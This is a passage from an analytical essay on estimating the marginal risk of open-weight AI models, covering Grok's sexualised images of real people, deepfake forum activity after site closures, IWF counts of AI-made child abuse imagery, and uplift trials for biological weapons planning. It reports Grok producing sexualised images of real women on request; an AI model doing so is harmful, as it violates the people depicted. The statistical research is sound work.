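| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCDH | December 29 to about January 8 | Sexualised images of anyone, including swimwear | 65% of images |
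| Conger and colleagues | Early January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of images |
| AI Forensics | Report dated January 5 | People in "minimal attire" | 53% of images |
| *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* | February 19 to March 27 | Explicit requests for sexual images of real people that Grok fulfilled | About 3% of image conversations |

Conger and colleagues used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand. Their percentage implies about 1.8 million images. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), which covered more than 20,000 images, found that 81% of the people in minimal attire were women. All three January studies put the share at around half, and they differ in the direction one would expect from their definitions. The detection company Copyleaks reported a very different figure, quoted in Indicator's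 *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. Its "conservative" estimate was roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it observed on December 31. CCDH's total works out at 190 a minute, but it uses a looser category and covers a longer period and all of Grok's images.

The fall from 65% to 3% doesn't measure how well X's restrictions worked, because *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* also used a much narrower definition, which nobody has applied to the images from early January. The restrictions should still have reduced the share. X limited image generation on the platform to paying users on January 8 or 9, and on January 14 it stopped Grok there from undressing real people.

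Grok temporarily raised the baseline for judging an open image model's marginal risk. In the first week of January, anyone on X could use Grok to get a picture of a real woman in a bikini for free, without installing anything, so an open model added little for that purpose. Two weeks later, after Grok was restricted on X, an open model added more. The baseline didn't fall all the way, because the restrictions didn't apply to Grok's own app and website. The images affected were also mostly mild compared with what open models can produce, and offenders who avoid services that might keep their data would never have considered Grok a substitute.

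The surge also suggests that open models were not a close substitute for most people who used Grok to make sexualised images. Open-weight image models had been free to download for more than three years when Grok's output rose 14-fold within days. Even if every image from the nine days before December 31 had been sexualised, the *Times* estimate implies an increase of about 1.5 million. It's hard to believe that most of these users were already making such images elsewhere, though some may have been, given that MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

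### What happens when a source closes

Researchers can also study substitution by observing what people do after they lose a source. The deepfake pornography site MrDeepFakes shut down on May 5, 2025, when a service provider withdrew. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-made ones. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) treated the two events as one intervention and measured activity on 4chan and two unnamed forums.

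To estimate how much activity there would have been without the intervention, they used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other sections of the same site, such as those for ordinary pornography. They chose the weights so that activity in the mix closely matched activity in the deepfake section before the intervention, and they took any later difference between the two as the effect.

Activity in the main sections went up. One unnamed forum had on average 737 more posts a week than its synthetic control and 111 more new contributors. The other had 103 more posts in its AI-generated section, while its sections for fakes and celebrities showed no significant change. 4chan's board for adult requests had 3,294 more posts a week. The researchers read 1,000 opening posts from that board and classed 86% as requests for synthetic sexual images of real people.

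To check whether such gaps could arise by chance, the calculation was repeated for sections that the intervention should not have affected. The deepfake sections that rose had the most extreme results in every comparison. On 4chan there were only ten sections to compare, so a result this extreme would occur by chance one time in ten.

The results make it unlikely that the shutdown and the new law reduced activity on these sites. They're weaker evidence that people moved there from MrDeepFakes. On the first forum, posts began to rise relative to the control in March, before either event. A hack or other incident took 4chan offline for 11 days in April. AI image tools were also improving throughout the period, which could have made AI sections grow faster than ordinary pornography even if MrDeepFakes had stayed open.

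The increase was also larger than a simple move from MrDeepFakes would explain. MrDeepFakes had about 49,000 posts over seven years, an average of about 134 a week. The first forum's increase alone was more than five times that. MrDeepFakes was probably busier than its average at the end, but much of the growth on other forums must have had another source. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that there was net growth as well as displacement.

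This study concerns websites, not models, so it can't provide a substitution share for an open model. Even calculating the share for MrDeepFakes would require following its users and counting how many resumed elsewhere. The study does suggest that an analyst shouldn't assume acts stop when one source disappears, at least among people committed enough to post on a specialist forum.

### Election fakes that didn't need AI

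Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who also worked on the six-step framework, tried to judge substitution case by case for political deepfakes. Their essay *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, examines all 78 cases of AI use in the 2024 elections that *WIRED* had collected from around the world.

They first asked whether the person behind each case meant to deceive anyone. In 39 cases, they found no such intent. For instance, a candidate in California who had lost his voice openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. For the other 39, they estimated what similar content would have cost to make without AI, by hiring an actor, a video editor or someone skilled in Photoshop. The estimate was never more than a few hundred dollars. One video in the database used a hired actor and no AI.

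People also widely used cheaper methods than AI. The News Literacy Project, which tracked misinformation in the US election, found seven times as many "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down speech or misleading cuts, as AI-made items. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that demand limits political misinformation, because people mostly accept false stories that fit what they already believe, and a crude fake is good enough for that audience.

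In the earlier example, this would mean that nearly all deceptive election fakes replaced fakes that would have been made without AI, so the marginal risk of any AI model, open or closed, was close to zero. The evidence for this is fairly good in well-known cases where only a few people made the fakes. The fake Biden robocall used one fixed recording, which a voice impersonator could also have made, and the political consultant behind it had hired someone to produce the audio anyway.

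Kapoor and Narayanan's database contains only cases that someone noticed and recognised as AI, so it would often miss fakes sent privately to small groups. They acknowledge that entries may be missing, but note that a similar list from the German Marshall Fund, covering a longer period, had only 133. They also established only what people *could* have done without AI, while marginal risk depends on what people *would* have done. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the robocall audio took 20 minutes to make and cost one dollar. A political consultant could still afford a few hundred dollars for an impersonator, but that price would stop a teenager who wants to embarrass a classmate.

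Price may also be the wrong thing to look at. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) criticises explanations of this kind for concentrating on cost, quality and distribution. It reports that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone, because hidden deception could bring legal trouble or damage their reputation. If so, cheaper tools would change little for people who work under their own names, although those risks hardly restrain an anonymous user of an image board.

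### Ease can change who acts

Those who consider open models more dangerous than older tools usually argue that lower effort brings in people who would otherwise have done nothing. The argument can be put simply. Let N(c) be the number of people who would commit a harmful act if it cost them c in money, time and effort. If each commits one act, then:

marginal acts = N(cost with the open model) − N(cost with the next best tool)

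Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of the next best tool. To estimate how many acts a free tool adds, one also needs to know how quickly the number of people willing to act falls as the cost rises. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people who would make one fake if the tool were free, and the next best tool costs $200. If the first group consists of political operatives, 950 might still make a fake at that price, so the free tool adds 50. If the second consists of schoolchildren, perhaps 50 would, so the free tool adds 950, even though the price difference is the same.

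Sexual imagery probably resembles the second group more. A political fake needs a large audience to have any effect, so its maker has other expenses and usually a budget. A sexual fake can do serious harm even if only the victim or one school class sees it, and many people make them on a whim. Imran Ahmed, who heads CCDH, made a similar point about Grok, telling the *Times* that earlier nudifying tools never had its "distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform".

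Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, provide some evidence that lower barriers have changed who the victims are. They collected 41 days of posts from 4chan's adult requests board in early 2026 and identified 24,105 synthetic sexual images and videos of real people. Non-celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. According to a commercial detector, models from the open-weight Stable Diffusion family produced more than 42% of the images, and Wan, an open video model, produced two thirds of the videos.

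Cui and colleagues attribute the change in victims partly to easier tools, because older face-swapping software took skill and worked best for people with many photographs online. That is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the change. The earlier research centred on sites such as MrDeepFakes, which allowed only celebrities as targets, whereas 4chan has no such rule. That difference in rules could account for much of the gap, even if the technology had not changed.

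It is also hard to say who the actor is on this board, because many members ask someone else to make the picture instead of running a model themselves. A small group of producers fulfils these requests, and the busiest accounted for 780 items. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that people made the same kind of request on this board when the tool was Photoshop. The effort of asking has hardly changed since then, but each picture takes the producer much less time, so one volunteer can fulfil far more requests. Some of those pictures replace ones that would have been made in Photoshop, and the rest exist only because the volunteer now has time to make them.

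The substitution share may also differ between frequent and occasional users. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, the confirmed cases came from 839 users. The 170 users with more than one case accounted for 56% of the total, and nine people accounted for 20%. If all the repeat users would have found another tool and none of the others would have, the substitution share would be 56%. That split is only a guess, and real behaviour is surely less tidy, but it shows why a single share for all users can mislead. A policy that discourages hundreds of occasional users may still leave most of the images if it doesn't affect the few who make them regularly.

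## Why image and video generation is too new to show a trend

NTIA also said precise estimates are hard to produce because image and video generation is new. If yearly counts of abusive images had been steady for a decade and then jumped after an open model's release, the old level would be a fair guess at the baseline, or what would have happened without the release. No such long-running count exists. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) keeps one of the few yearly counts of AI-made abuse imagery, but it began monitoring AI only in early 2023, after Stable Diffusion was released.

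### Four trends from the same two years

The Foundation's yearly totals seem to show rapid growth, at a rate that depends on what one counts. IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* lists 193 reports with realistic AI-made abuse imagery in 2024, containing 7,063 images and videos. For 2025, IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* lists 491 reports and 8,029 images and videos. Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 in 2024.

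Subtracting the videos leaves 7,050 still images in 2024 and 4,586 in 2025, so still images fell by about a third while videos rose sharply. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, which covers only still images, confirms the 2025 figure.

| What the Foundation counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports with realistic AI-made imagery | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Images and videos together | 7,063 | 8,029 | +14% |
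| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
| Still images | 7,050 | 4,586 | −35% |

All four changes are correct. The number of reports grew much faster than the number of items because the average report contained about 37 items in 2024 and 16 in 2025. The percentage increase for videos is so large mainly because the 2024 count was small. If analysts had found 13 more videos that year, the percentage increase would have been half as large.

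The Foundation's descriptions of the trend vary too. In *Harm without limits*, its chief executive writes that the volume and severity of AI imagery have "increased exponentially" since October 2023, while the executive summary says volumes continue to "rise steadily". A 14% increase in the total fits the summary better.

The Foundation has also revised its figures slightly. Its two-year total of 15,036 images and videos implies 7,007 for 2024, 56 fewer than it first published. Still images fell by about a third either way, so the pattern is the same.

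### Where the analysts look

Some of these changes may have little to do with how much material offenders make. IWF cautions that its total depends on where its analysts look for abuse imagery and on what the public reports. A few large finds can also change the total considerably. All 7,063 items in 2024 came from fewer than 200 reports, and IWF notes that some creators generate large sets of images of the same child. If analysts had found a few such sets in January 2025 instead of December 2024, the fall in still images would have been smaller.

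The yearly counts of reports also exclude the AI images in a snapshot of one dark web forum that the IWF took for its 2023 report, which it updated in 2024. If the IWF processed such a forum in the usual way, that year's total could rise even if what people posted had not changed.

AI images are also hard to recognise. In 2024, the IWF recorded an image as AI-made only if its source or metadata suggested it, and warned that the true number could be higher. Its analysts used to recognise many AI images by their overly polished look, but the IWF reports that this no longer worked in 2025, when some were grainy and badly lit like ordinary photographs. The count of still images could therefore have fallen partly because analysts recognised fewer of them. This probably isn't the main reason, because an analyst who relies on the source doesn't need the image to look artificial.

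In 2025, the Foundation confirmed 449,298 still images as abuse imagery and classified 1% of them as AI-made. If another 1% of the rest were AI-made but mistaken for photographs, the true number of AI-made images would be nearly twice the reported count.

### The trend reversed within six months

The count of still images then rose steeply. The Foundation assessed 6,310 AI-made images as abuse imagery in the first half of 2026, according to an October news report, *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the total for all of 2025 as 4,512, slightly below the 4,586 published earlier.

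The 40% increase in the headlines compares six months with all of 2025, so it understates the change in pace. The monthly rate was about 2.8 times that of 2025. But 2025 was a low year for still images, and the monthly rate was about 80% higher than in 2024. The new figures also exclude videos, so they can't show whether offenders were making more material overall or had partly gone back to still images.

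Extrapolating from the 2024 and 2025 figures would have given badly wrong predictions for 2026. Another 35% fall would have meant about 3,000 still images in the whole year, but the analysts found more than twice that many in six months. If videos had grown at the same rate again, there would be more than 900,000 in 2026. Two full years of data always fit a steady trend exactly, so the fit doesn't show that the trend will continue.

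Children's own reports are a partial check, because they don't depend on where analysts look. The Foundation's Report Remove service lets under-18s in the UK confidentially report sexual images of themselves and have them taken down. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), a Ukrainian news report citing the *Guardian*, gives 420 reports in 2026 from children who believed someone had faked or altered an image of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

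Neither news report gives the end date for the count of 420, so it is unclear how fast the children's reports grew. If the count ended in June, the monthly rate more than doubled, but if it ended in late September, the rate rose by about 40%. Either way, the children's reports and the analysts' count both point to an increase, which makes it more likely that the increase is real. Some of the rise in reports could still reflect more children having heard of the service.

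### Did open video models cause the surge in videos?

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) links the videos to open models, making this one of the few cases where a harm count can be compared directly with a type of release. The IWF reports that developers released several open-source video models in 2025 and that offenders started using them immediately. Before that, its analysts had mostly seen face swaps and similar edits of existing footage. Within a year they were seeing long, fully generated videos, some with sound. However, the IWF says only that the new models "may also have contributed" to the rise.

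The explanation is plausible because the timing fits and offenders on dark web forums tend to avoid closed video models, which were also improving. A rise from 13 videos to thousands is hard to explain another way, unless analysts started looking in very different places.

Even if open models made all the extra videos possible, they may not have added that many abusive items overall. IWF suggests that people who had been making still images may have switched to videos. It doesn't record such switches, but its analysts say they have seen them. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of videos rose by 3,430 and the number of still images fell by 2,464, a net increase of 966 items. If the whole fall in still images came from people switching, and each video they made replaced one image, 72% of the extra videos were substitutes for still images.

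The switch would still be harmful. In 2025, 65% of the AI-made videos fell into Category A, the most severe category of abuse under UK law, compared with 23% of the AI-made still images. Counting each video or photograph as one item would miss most of this change.

### How often the tools changed

Researchers have had little time to observe any one generation of image and video models. The table lists some of the main releases and the counts that the Foundation published for each year:

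| Year | Open-weight models | Closed models | The Foundation's AI count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | | DALL-E | None |
| 2022 | Stable Diffusion | DALL-E 2, Midjourney | None |
| 2023 | Stable Diffusion XL | DALL-E 3 | 51 reports |
| 2024 | Flux (August) | Sora (opened to the public in December) | 245 reports |
| 2025 | Wan (February) and other video models | Grok Imagine, Sora 2 | 491 reports of realistic imagery |
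| 2026 | Stable Diffusion and Wan still in use on 4chan | Grok restricted on X (January) | 6,310 still images by June |

The counts for 2023 and 2024 include non-photographic images such as cartoons, which UK law treats separately. Without them, there were 42 reports in 2023 and 193 in 2024.

This series has no count from before Stable Diffusion's release, so nobody can use it to compare the years before and after. Even if the number of AI-made abuse images before 2022 was practically zero, that would not be the full baseline for marginal risk, which also includes fakes made with older tools. A series that counts only AI-made images would leave those out.

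After 2022, each yearly figure reflects a somewhat different set of tools. Hawkins and colleagues point out that few people fine-tuned open image models before 2024, because it was expensive and the results were hard to control. The 2023 figures therefore come from a time when most users had only the original models. The 2024 figures cover a few months when Flux was available, and the 2025 figures include the first widely used open video models. People also keep using old models after new ones arrive, as the 4chan data from early 2026 show, so the effects of successive releases overlap.

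### Rules written for larger models

Regulation was also slow to cover image models. Executive Order 14110 had asked NTIA about "dual-use foundation models", which it defined partly by their size. *Policy Approaches*, the chapter on government options in NTIA's 2024 report, puts the threshold at 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. It acknowledges that people were making CSAM and NCII with open models "well below" that size. NTIA's example was Stable Diffusion 3, a suite of models with between 800 million and 8 billion parameters. The versions people could already download were even smaller.

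A size threshold makes some sense for language models, where more parameters have generally meant more ability. But this kind of abuse requires only a convincing picture of a person, which a fairly small image model can already produce. Restrictions on models above the threshold would therefore not have covered the models used for this abuse, as NTIA recognised when it listed the drawbacks of restricting open weights. Monitoring only the larger models would have missed them too.

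Image models didn't stay that small for long. Flux, released within days of NTIA's report, has 12 billion parameters. Size was only one part of the order's definition, so Flux wouldn't automatically have met it, but by August 2024 the size threshold no longer excluded the leading open image models, as it had in July.

Criminal law took longer to change. The Foundation published its first report on AI-made abuse imagery in October 2023. In February 2025, the UK government announced plans to criminalise creating or supplying an AI model designed to produce such imagery. Parliament was still debating the bill when *Harm without limits* came out in 2026. By October 2026 the offence was law, punishable by up to five years in prison. EU institutions were still negotiating a similar ban when the Foundation published its 2026 report.

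New laws also make the trend harder to measure. Once it is a crime to possess an image-generating model of this kind, police have a reason to search for such models and record them. Recorded cases could then rise in the year the law takes effect, even if fewer people were using the models.

### Comparing changes with a control group

Economists often face a similar problem when a law or a price changes at a time when much else is changing too. One common solution is called difference in differences. The researcher takes a group affected by the event and a control group that the event didn't affect, and compares how much each changed:

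effect = (affected after − affected before) − (control after − control before)

Suppose a website's section for AI-made fakes goes from 1,000 posts a week to 1,500 after a new model comes out, while its section for ordinary photographs goes from 2,000 to 2,200. The fakes section gained 500 posts and the control section gained 200, so the estimated effect of the model is 300 posts a week. (These figures are invented.)

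The subtraction removes anything that affected both sections equally, such as a rise in the site's popularity. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that both sections would have changed by the same amount without the new model. A researcher can't test this assumption directly, but can check whether the sections moved together before the model came out.

The estimate also depends on whether "the same amount" means the same number of posts or the same percentage. The control section grew by 10%. If the fakes section would also have grown by 10% without the model, it would have reached 1,100 posts, and the model's effect is 400 posts instead of 300. When the two groups start at different levels, their trends can't be parallel in both numbers of posts and percentages unless neither group would have changed.

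The control group must also be unaffected by the event. The Foundation's figures show what happens when it isn't. Suppose a researcher treats videos as the group affected by the open video models of 2025, and still images as the control group:

(3,443 − 13) − (4,586 − 7,050) = 3,430 + 2,464 = 5,894

The method would then attribute 5,894 additional videos to the new models, although analysts found only 3,443 in total. The fall in still images is meant to represent what would have happened to videos without the new models, but if people stopped making still images because they could now make videos, the new models caused that fall too. The formula then double-counts each person who switched, as a video gained and an image lost.

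### What the release of Flux shows

The release of Flux, an important open image model, in August 2024 seems like a good opportunity to apply the method. Hawkins and colleagues counted the models tagged "Celebrity" that people uploaded to Civitai each month. Uploads jumped substantially that August and were almost 2,400 in December, the last month they covered. They suggest that Flux may have started a new era for people who want to make images of real individuals.

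A before-and-after comparison alone can't establish that Flux increased uploads of models of real people, because uploads had been growing since Civitai opened and cheaper fine-tuning was spreading at the same time. Other uploads to Civitai, such as models of artistic styles, could serve as a control group. If those jumped just as much in August, Flux would have increased uploads across the site, rather than models of real people in particular.

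In the study's sample of add-ons from Civitai, models of real people made up 35% of those for Flux but only 11% of those for Stable Diffusion. Their share of Flux add-ons grew steadily after Flux's release and reached 44% in December. So Flux was used disproportionately for models of real people, but the Stable Diffusion figure includes add-ons from years when people fine-tuned differently, and some of those who chose Flux would presumably have made the same add-on for Stable Diffusion.

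### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Researchers might also learn from the reverse case, when a source of models disappears. In 2025, Civitai banned models that depict real people. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) had surveyed 221,304 models and other files on the site and identified 33,804 of them, about 15%, as add-ons depicting real people.

The number of such models on Civitai would fall after the ban whether or not the ban prevented any abuse. People who had already downloaded a model could have kept using it. Measuring the ban's effect on abuse would require knowing how many abusive images people made before and after it, and nobody has that figure.

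*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* cites investigations suggesting that people soon moved about 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. This is roughly 15% of the number the survey had found on Civitai, but it covers only one destination. Hawkins and colleagues had found just 197 models of real people on Hugging Face at the end of 2024. The two numbers aren't fully comparable, since the 197 excludes rarely downloaded models and those without "Flux", "Stable Diffusion" or "SD" in their names. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that the ban changed what Hugging Face hosted.

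This movement also rules out using Hugging Face, which had no new ban, as a control group for Civitai. If models move from one site to the other, the comparison would count each of them twice, once as a loss and once as a gain, as with the people who switched from still images to videos.

### Too many events in one spring

The closure of MrDeepFakes in May 2025 is the best-studied break of this kind. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other sections, which is a method related to difference in differences. Researchers who use it don't need to find a single section with the same trend, but they still have to assume that the match would have continued without the closure, that the closure did not affect the other sections, and that nothing else disrupted the sites.

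That last assumption is hard to accept for the spring of 2025:

- **March 16:** deadline for many websites to submit a risk assessment under the UK's Online Safety Act
- **April 14 to 25:** 4chan offline after an incident
- **April 23:** Civitai announces stricter content policies
- **April 28:** the US House of Representatives passes the TAKE IT DOWN Act
- **May 5:** MrDeepFakes closes
- **May 19:** the TAKE IT DOWN Act becomes law

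Because activity on one unnamed forum had begun to rise in March, the researchers repeated their calculation for that forum using the earlier UK deadline as the intervention date. The average gap between the forum's deepfake section and its synthetic control hardly changed, from 737 to 763 posts a week. But the earlier date matched the break in activity much better. With the original date, the control's average squared error was 79 times as large after the intervention as before it. With the UK deadline, it was 635 times as large.

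The ratio should increase somewhat, since an earlier date moves the weeks of divergence out of the "before" period. Still, the result suggests that the rise began before the House vote and before MrDeepFakes closed. Users may have been anticipating the American law or reacting to the British one, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that they can't separate the two. The rise may also have had a cause unrelated to either law.

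Better AI tools are one possible confounder, since they would have helped the deepfake sections more than the ordinary pornography in the control group, and reweighting the control group can't correct for that. Almost any control group for AI-made imagery has this weakness, because a suitable one contains little AI material and so doesn't respond to progress in AI.

### Where people went after other closures

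Studies of other sites show that activity often moves, but not always to where a researcher would first look. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) examined Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organised harassment, after internet companies began to block it in August 2022. Its users moved to the messaging service Telegram almost immediately, and activity there sometimes exceeded activity on the forum, but Lolcow Farm, a rival forum, saw no significant change.

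A researcher who watched only rival forums would have concluded that many Kiwi Farms users had given up. After MrDeepFakes closed, however, activity rose on the other sites that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied. To distinguish people who stop from people who move, a researcher would have to check every likely destination, including private channels and home computers that outsiders cannot observe.

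In an older example, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that MrDeepFakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum. They also cite research on two large American sex-advertising sites that closed in 2018, soon after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Within months, advertisements and visits had risen significantly on foreign sites outside the reach of US law, and the closures had no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women.

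These cases concern places where people meet and share material. Closing a website forces its users to look for another one, but someone who has downloaded a model doesn't need another source. If even closures had so little lasting effect, deleting a model from a hosting site probably has less effect on people who already have a copy. It may have more effect on newcomers, who would have to find the model first.

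### A release everywhere at once

Website closures and bans affect some groups more than others, so researchers can compare those groups. An open-weight release, however, reaches every country on the same day. Researchers could try comparing places by how many people have computers able to run the model. But richer countries would have more of these computers, and probably also more closed services, busier tip lines and more press coverage of AI. Given these differences, there is little reason to expect that recorded abuse in rich and poor countries would have followed parallel trends without the release.

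Releasing models more gradually, as some developers do, would help a little. NTIA discussed requiring staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step while watching for harm. One commenter proposed that developers first offer a model without publishing its weights, and publish them only if no substantial harm emerged over a sufficient period. This would at least record how people misuse the model while its developer can still monitor them.

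A staged release would give researchers a "before" period but no control group, since everyone would move to the next stage at the same time. Once the weights were public, the developer's records would also no longer cover much of the model's use, so they could not be used to compare the two periods fairly.

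## What experiments and capability tests can measure

Once a developer publishes a model, everyone can get it, and nobody is left without it to serve as a control group. In an experiment, researchers can create the missing group themselves. They recruit volunteers, let some of them use a model, and compare how well people do at a task with and without it. This is called an uplift study, and the difference in performance is the uplift:

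uplift = average result with the model − average result without it

Random assignment makes the comparison fair. If volunteers chose their own group, the most motivated might all choose the model, and their motivation would look like an effect of the model. The control group normally has internet access, because people without a model can still search the web. Researchers also have to decide beforehand how to measure the result, for example by an expert's score for a written plan or by a working sample from a laboratory.

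Experiments use the same subtraction as the definition of marginal risk, but they measure performance on one task instead of harm to society. Most published studies are about biological weapons, where there are no AI-assisted attacks to count.

### The first trials, in 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early trial by RAND, a US research organisation, in which 15 teams planned biological attacks on paper. RAND randomly assigned each team either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. AI CERTs, a training company, reports that each team had three members and up to 80 hours, and that judges scored the plans on a nine-point scale. Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average. RAND concluded that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of an attack.

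*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the p-value of RAND's result as 0.64. If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in 64% of such trials. Assuming the p-value belongs to the 0.22-point gap, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 points worse with the models to 0.8 points better, so a modest benefit would also fit the data.

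Days later, OpenAI published a larger study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Everyone answered five written tasks, and graders who didn't know who had used the model scored the answers for accuracy on a ten-point scale. With GPT-4, the biologists scored 0.88 points higher and the students 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the true effect could have been zero in both groups. OpenAI acknowledged that a study of this size could detect only very large effects.

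The students' smaller gain is hard to interpret. The biologists had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, whereas the students apparently had the ordinary version. Safeguards may therefore have limited the students' gain as much as inexperience did. The research version is the better guide to open-weight models, because users can remove those models' safeguards.

### Large gains on paper, unclear gains in the laboratory

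The 2024 trials tested only what people could write down. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. All had internet access, and 77, chosen at random, also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

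The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This range is consistent with the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters, more than doubling it, or having no effect.

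For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of people reached the step with models than without. Of the people with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success at a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the main result turned out uninformative, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

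In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. They gave 57 novices biology questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with models scored higher than the experts. Assignment was only partly random, because ten participants alternated between working with and without models. All the answers to the written and multiple-choice questions came from those ten, so the results for six of the eight sets of tasks are based on very few people.

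Both teams used largely the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the difference probably lies mostly in the tasks. A novice can copy a correct answer from a model without being able to carry out the procedure it describes. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show them how to handle a sample. They also struggled to get correct answers for a task that involved analysing DNA sequences.

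The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) published reflections by one of the trial's authors, who had wanted to test this gap. In early 2025, o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether that would help a beginner in a laboratory. The evidence so far suggests that written tests greatly overstated how much AI would help beginners there, at least for the models of mid-2025.

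The study by Gupta and colleagues, who include Amazon staff, is much larger. Its 527 participants, who had limited scientific training, wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, using either an unreleased model or ordinary web search. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. The study counted uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard.

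Good instructions did not reliably lead to better plans. Experts rated 69% of the model's chemical instructions and 68% of its radiological instructions as expert-level, but found that the model materially improved only the radiological plans. Perhaps people could already find most of what they needed for the chemical task through web search.

In the test of revised plans, participants wrote a plan without the model on the first day and improved it with the model on the second. No group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement could have come from having another day. The test of new plans doesn't have this problem.

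Amazon then trained the model to resist the dangerous requests and updated its content filters. The model no longer exceeded the thresholds when it was retested. For a closed model, the second test is the one that matters. If Amazon had published the weights, users could have removed the filters and tried to undo the training, so the first test would have been the better guide to the risk.

### How many people a trial needs

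Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. The actual rates were so low that, by their calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference even if the models had doubled the odds of success.

A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

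Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates without and with the model. The factor 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Each row of the table shows a doubling:

| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed in each group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | about 320 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |

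A trial needs more people to detect the same relative effect on a harder task. This makes catastrophic misuse difficult to study, because almost everyone fails the tasks that matter most. An eight-week laboratory trial with 640 people would be extremely expensive, and newer models would have replaced the ones it tested by the time it ended.

Amazon's study had 527 participants, but its test of new biological plans compared only 49 people who had the model with 90 who didn't. The researchers also required stronger evidence of a difference on each score because they were testing many scores at once. Their finding of no material uplift in biology therefore doesn't rule out a smaller benefit.

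Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a far smaller study, which the company ran before releasing Beam, its first open-weight model. Ten people had Beam and ten had Kimi K3, another open-weight model, and all had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 points for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi, but one Kimi user scored 56. Without that person, Kimi's average would have been 1.1.

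Reflection AI took this result as slight evidence that Beam was safer, but noted that the difference was not statistically significant. It also concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The study can't support that conclusion, because it had no comparison group working without a model. If one of ten users scores above zero, the true share of users who would do so could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. A median of zero also offers little reassurance about an attack, because only one person needs to complete it.

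Refusals could also explain some of Beam's low scores. In a separate test, Beam refused 65% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 36%. Someone who removed Beam's safeguards might get more help from it than these ten people did.

### Giving models the same test

Developers can avoid recruiting people by giving the models the same questions and comparing their scores. This is cheap, quick and easy to repeat with each new competing model. However, it measures capability, which is what the model can do by itself, instead of uplift, which is how much a person's performance improves.

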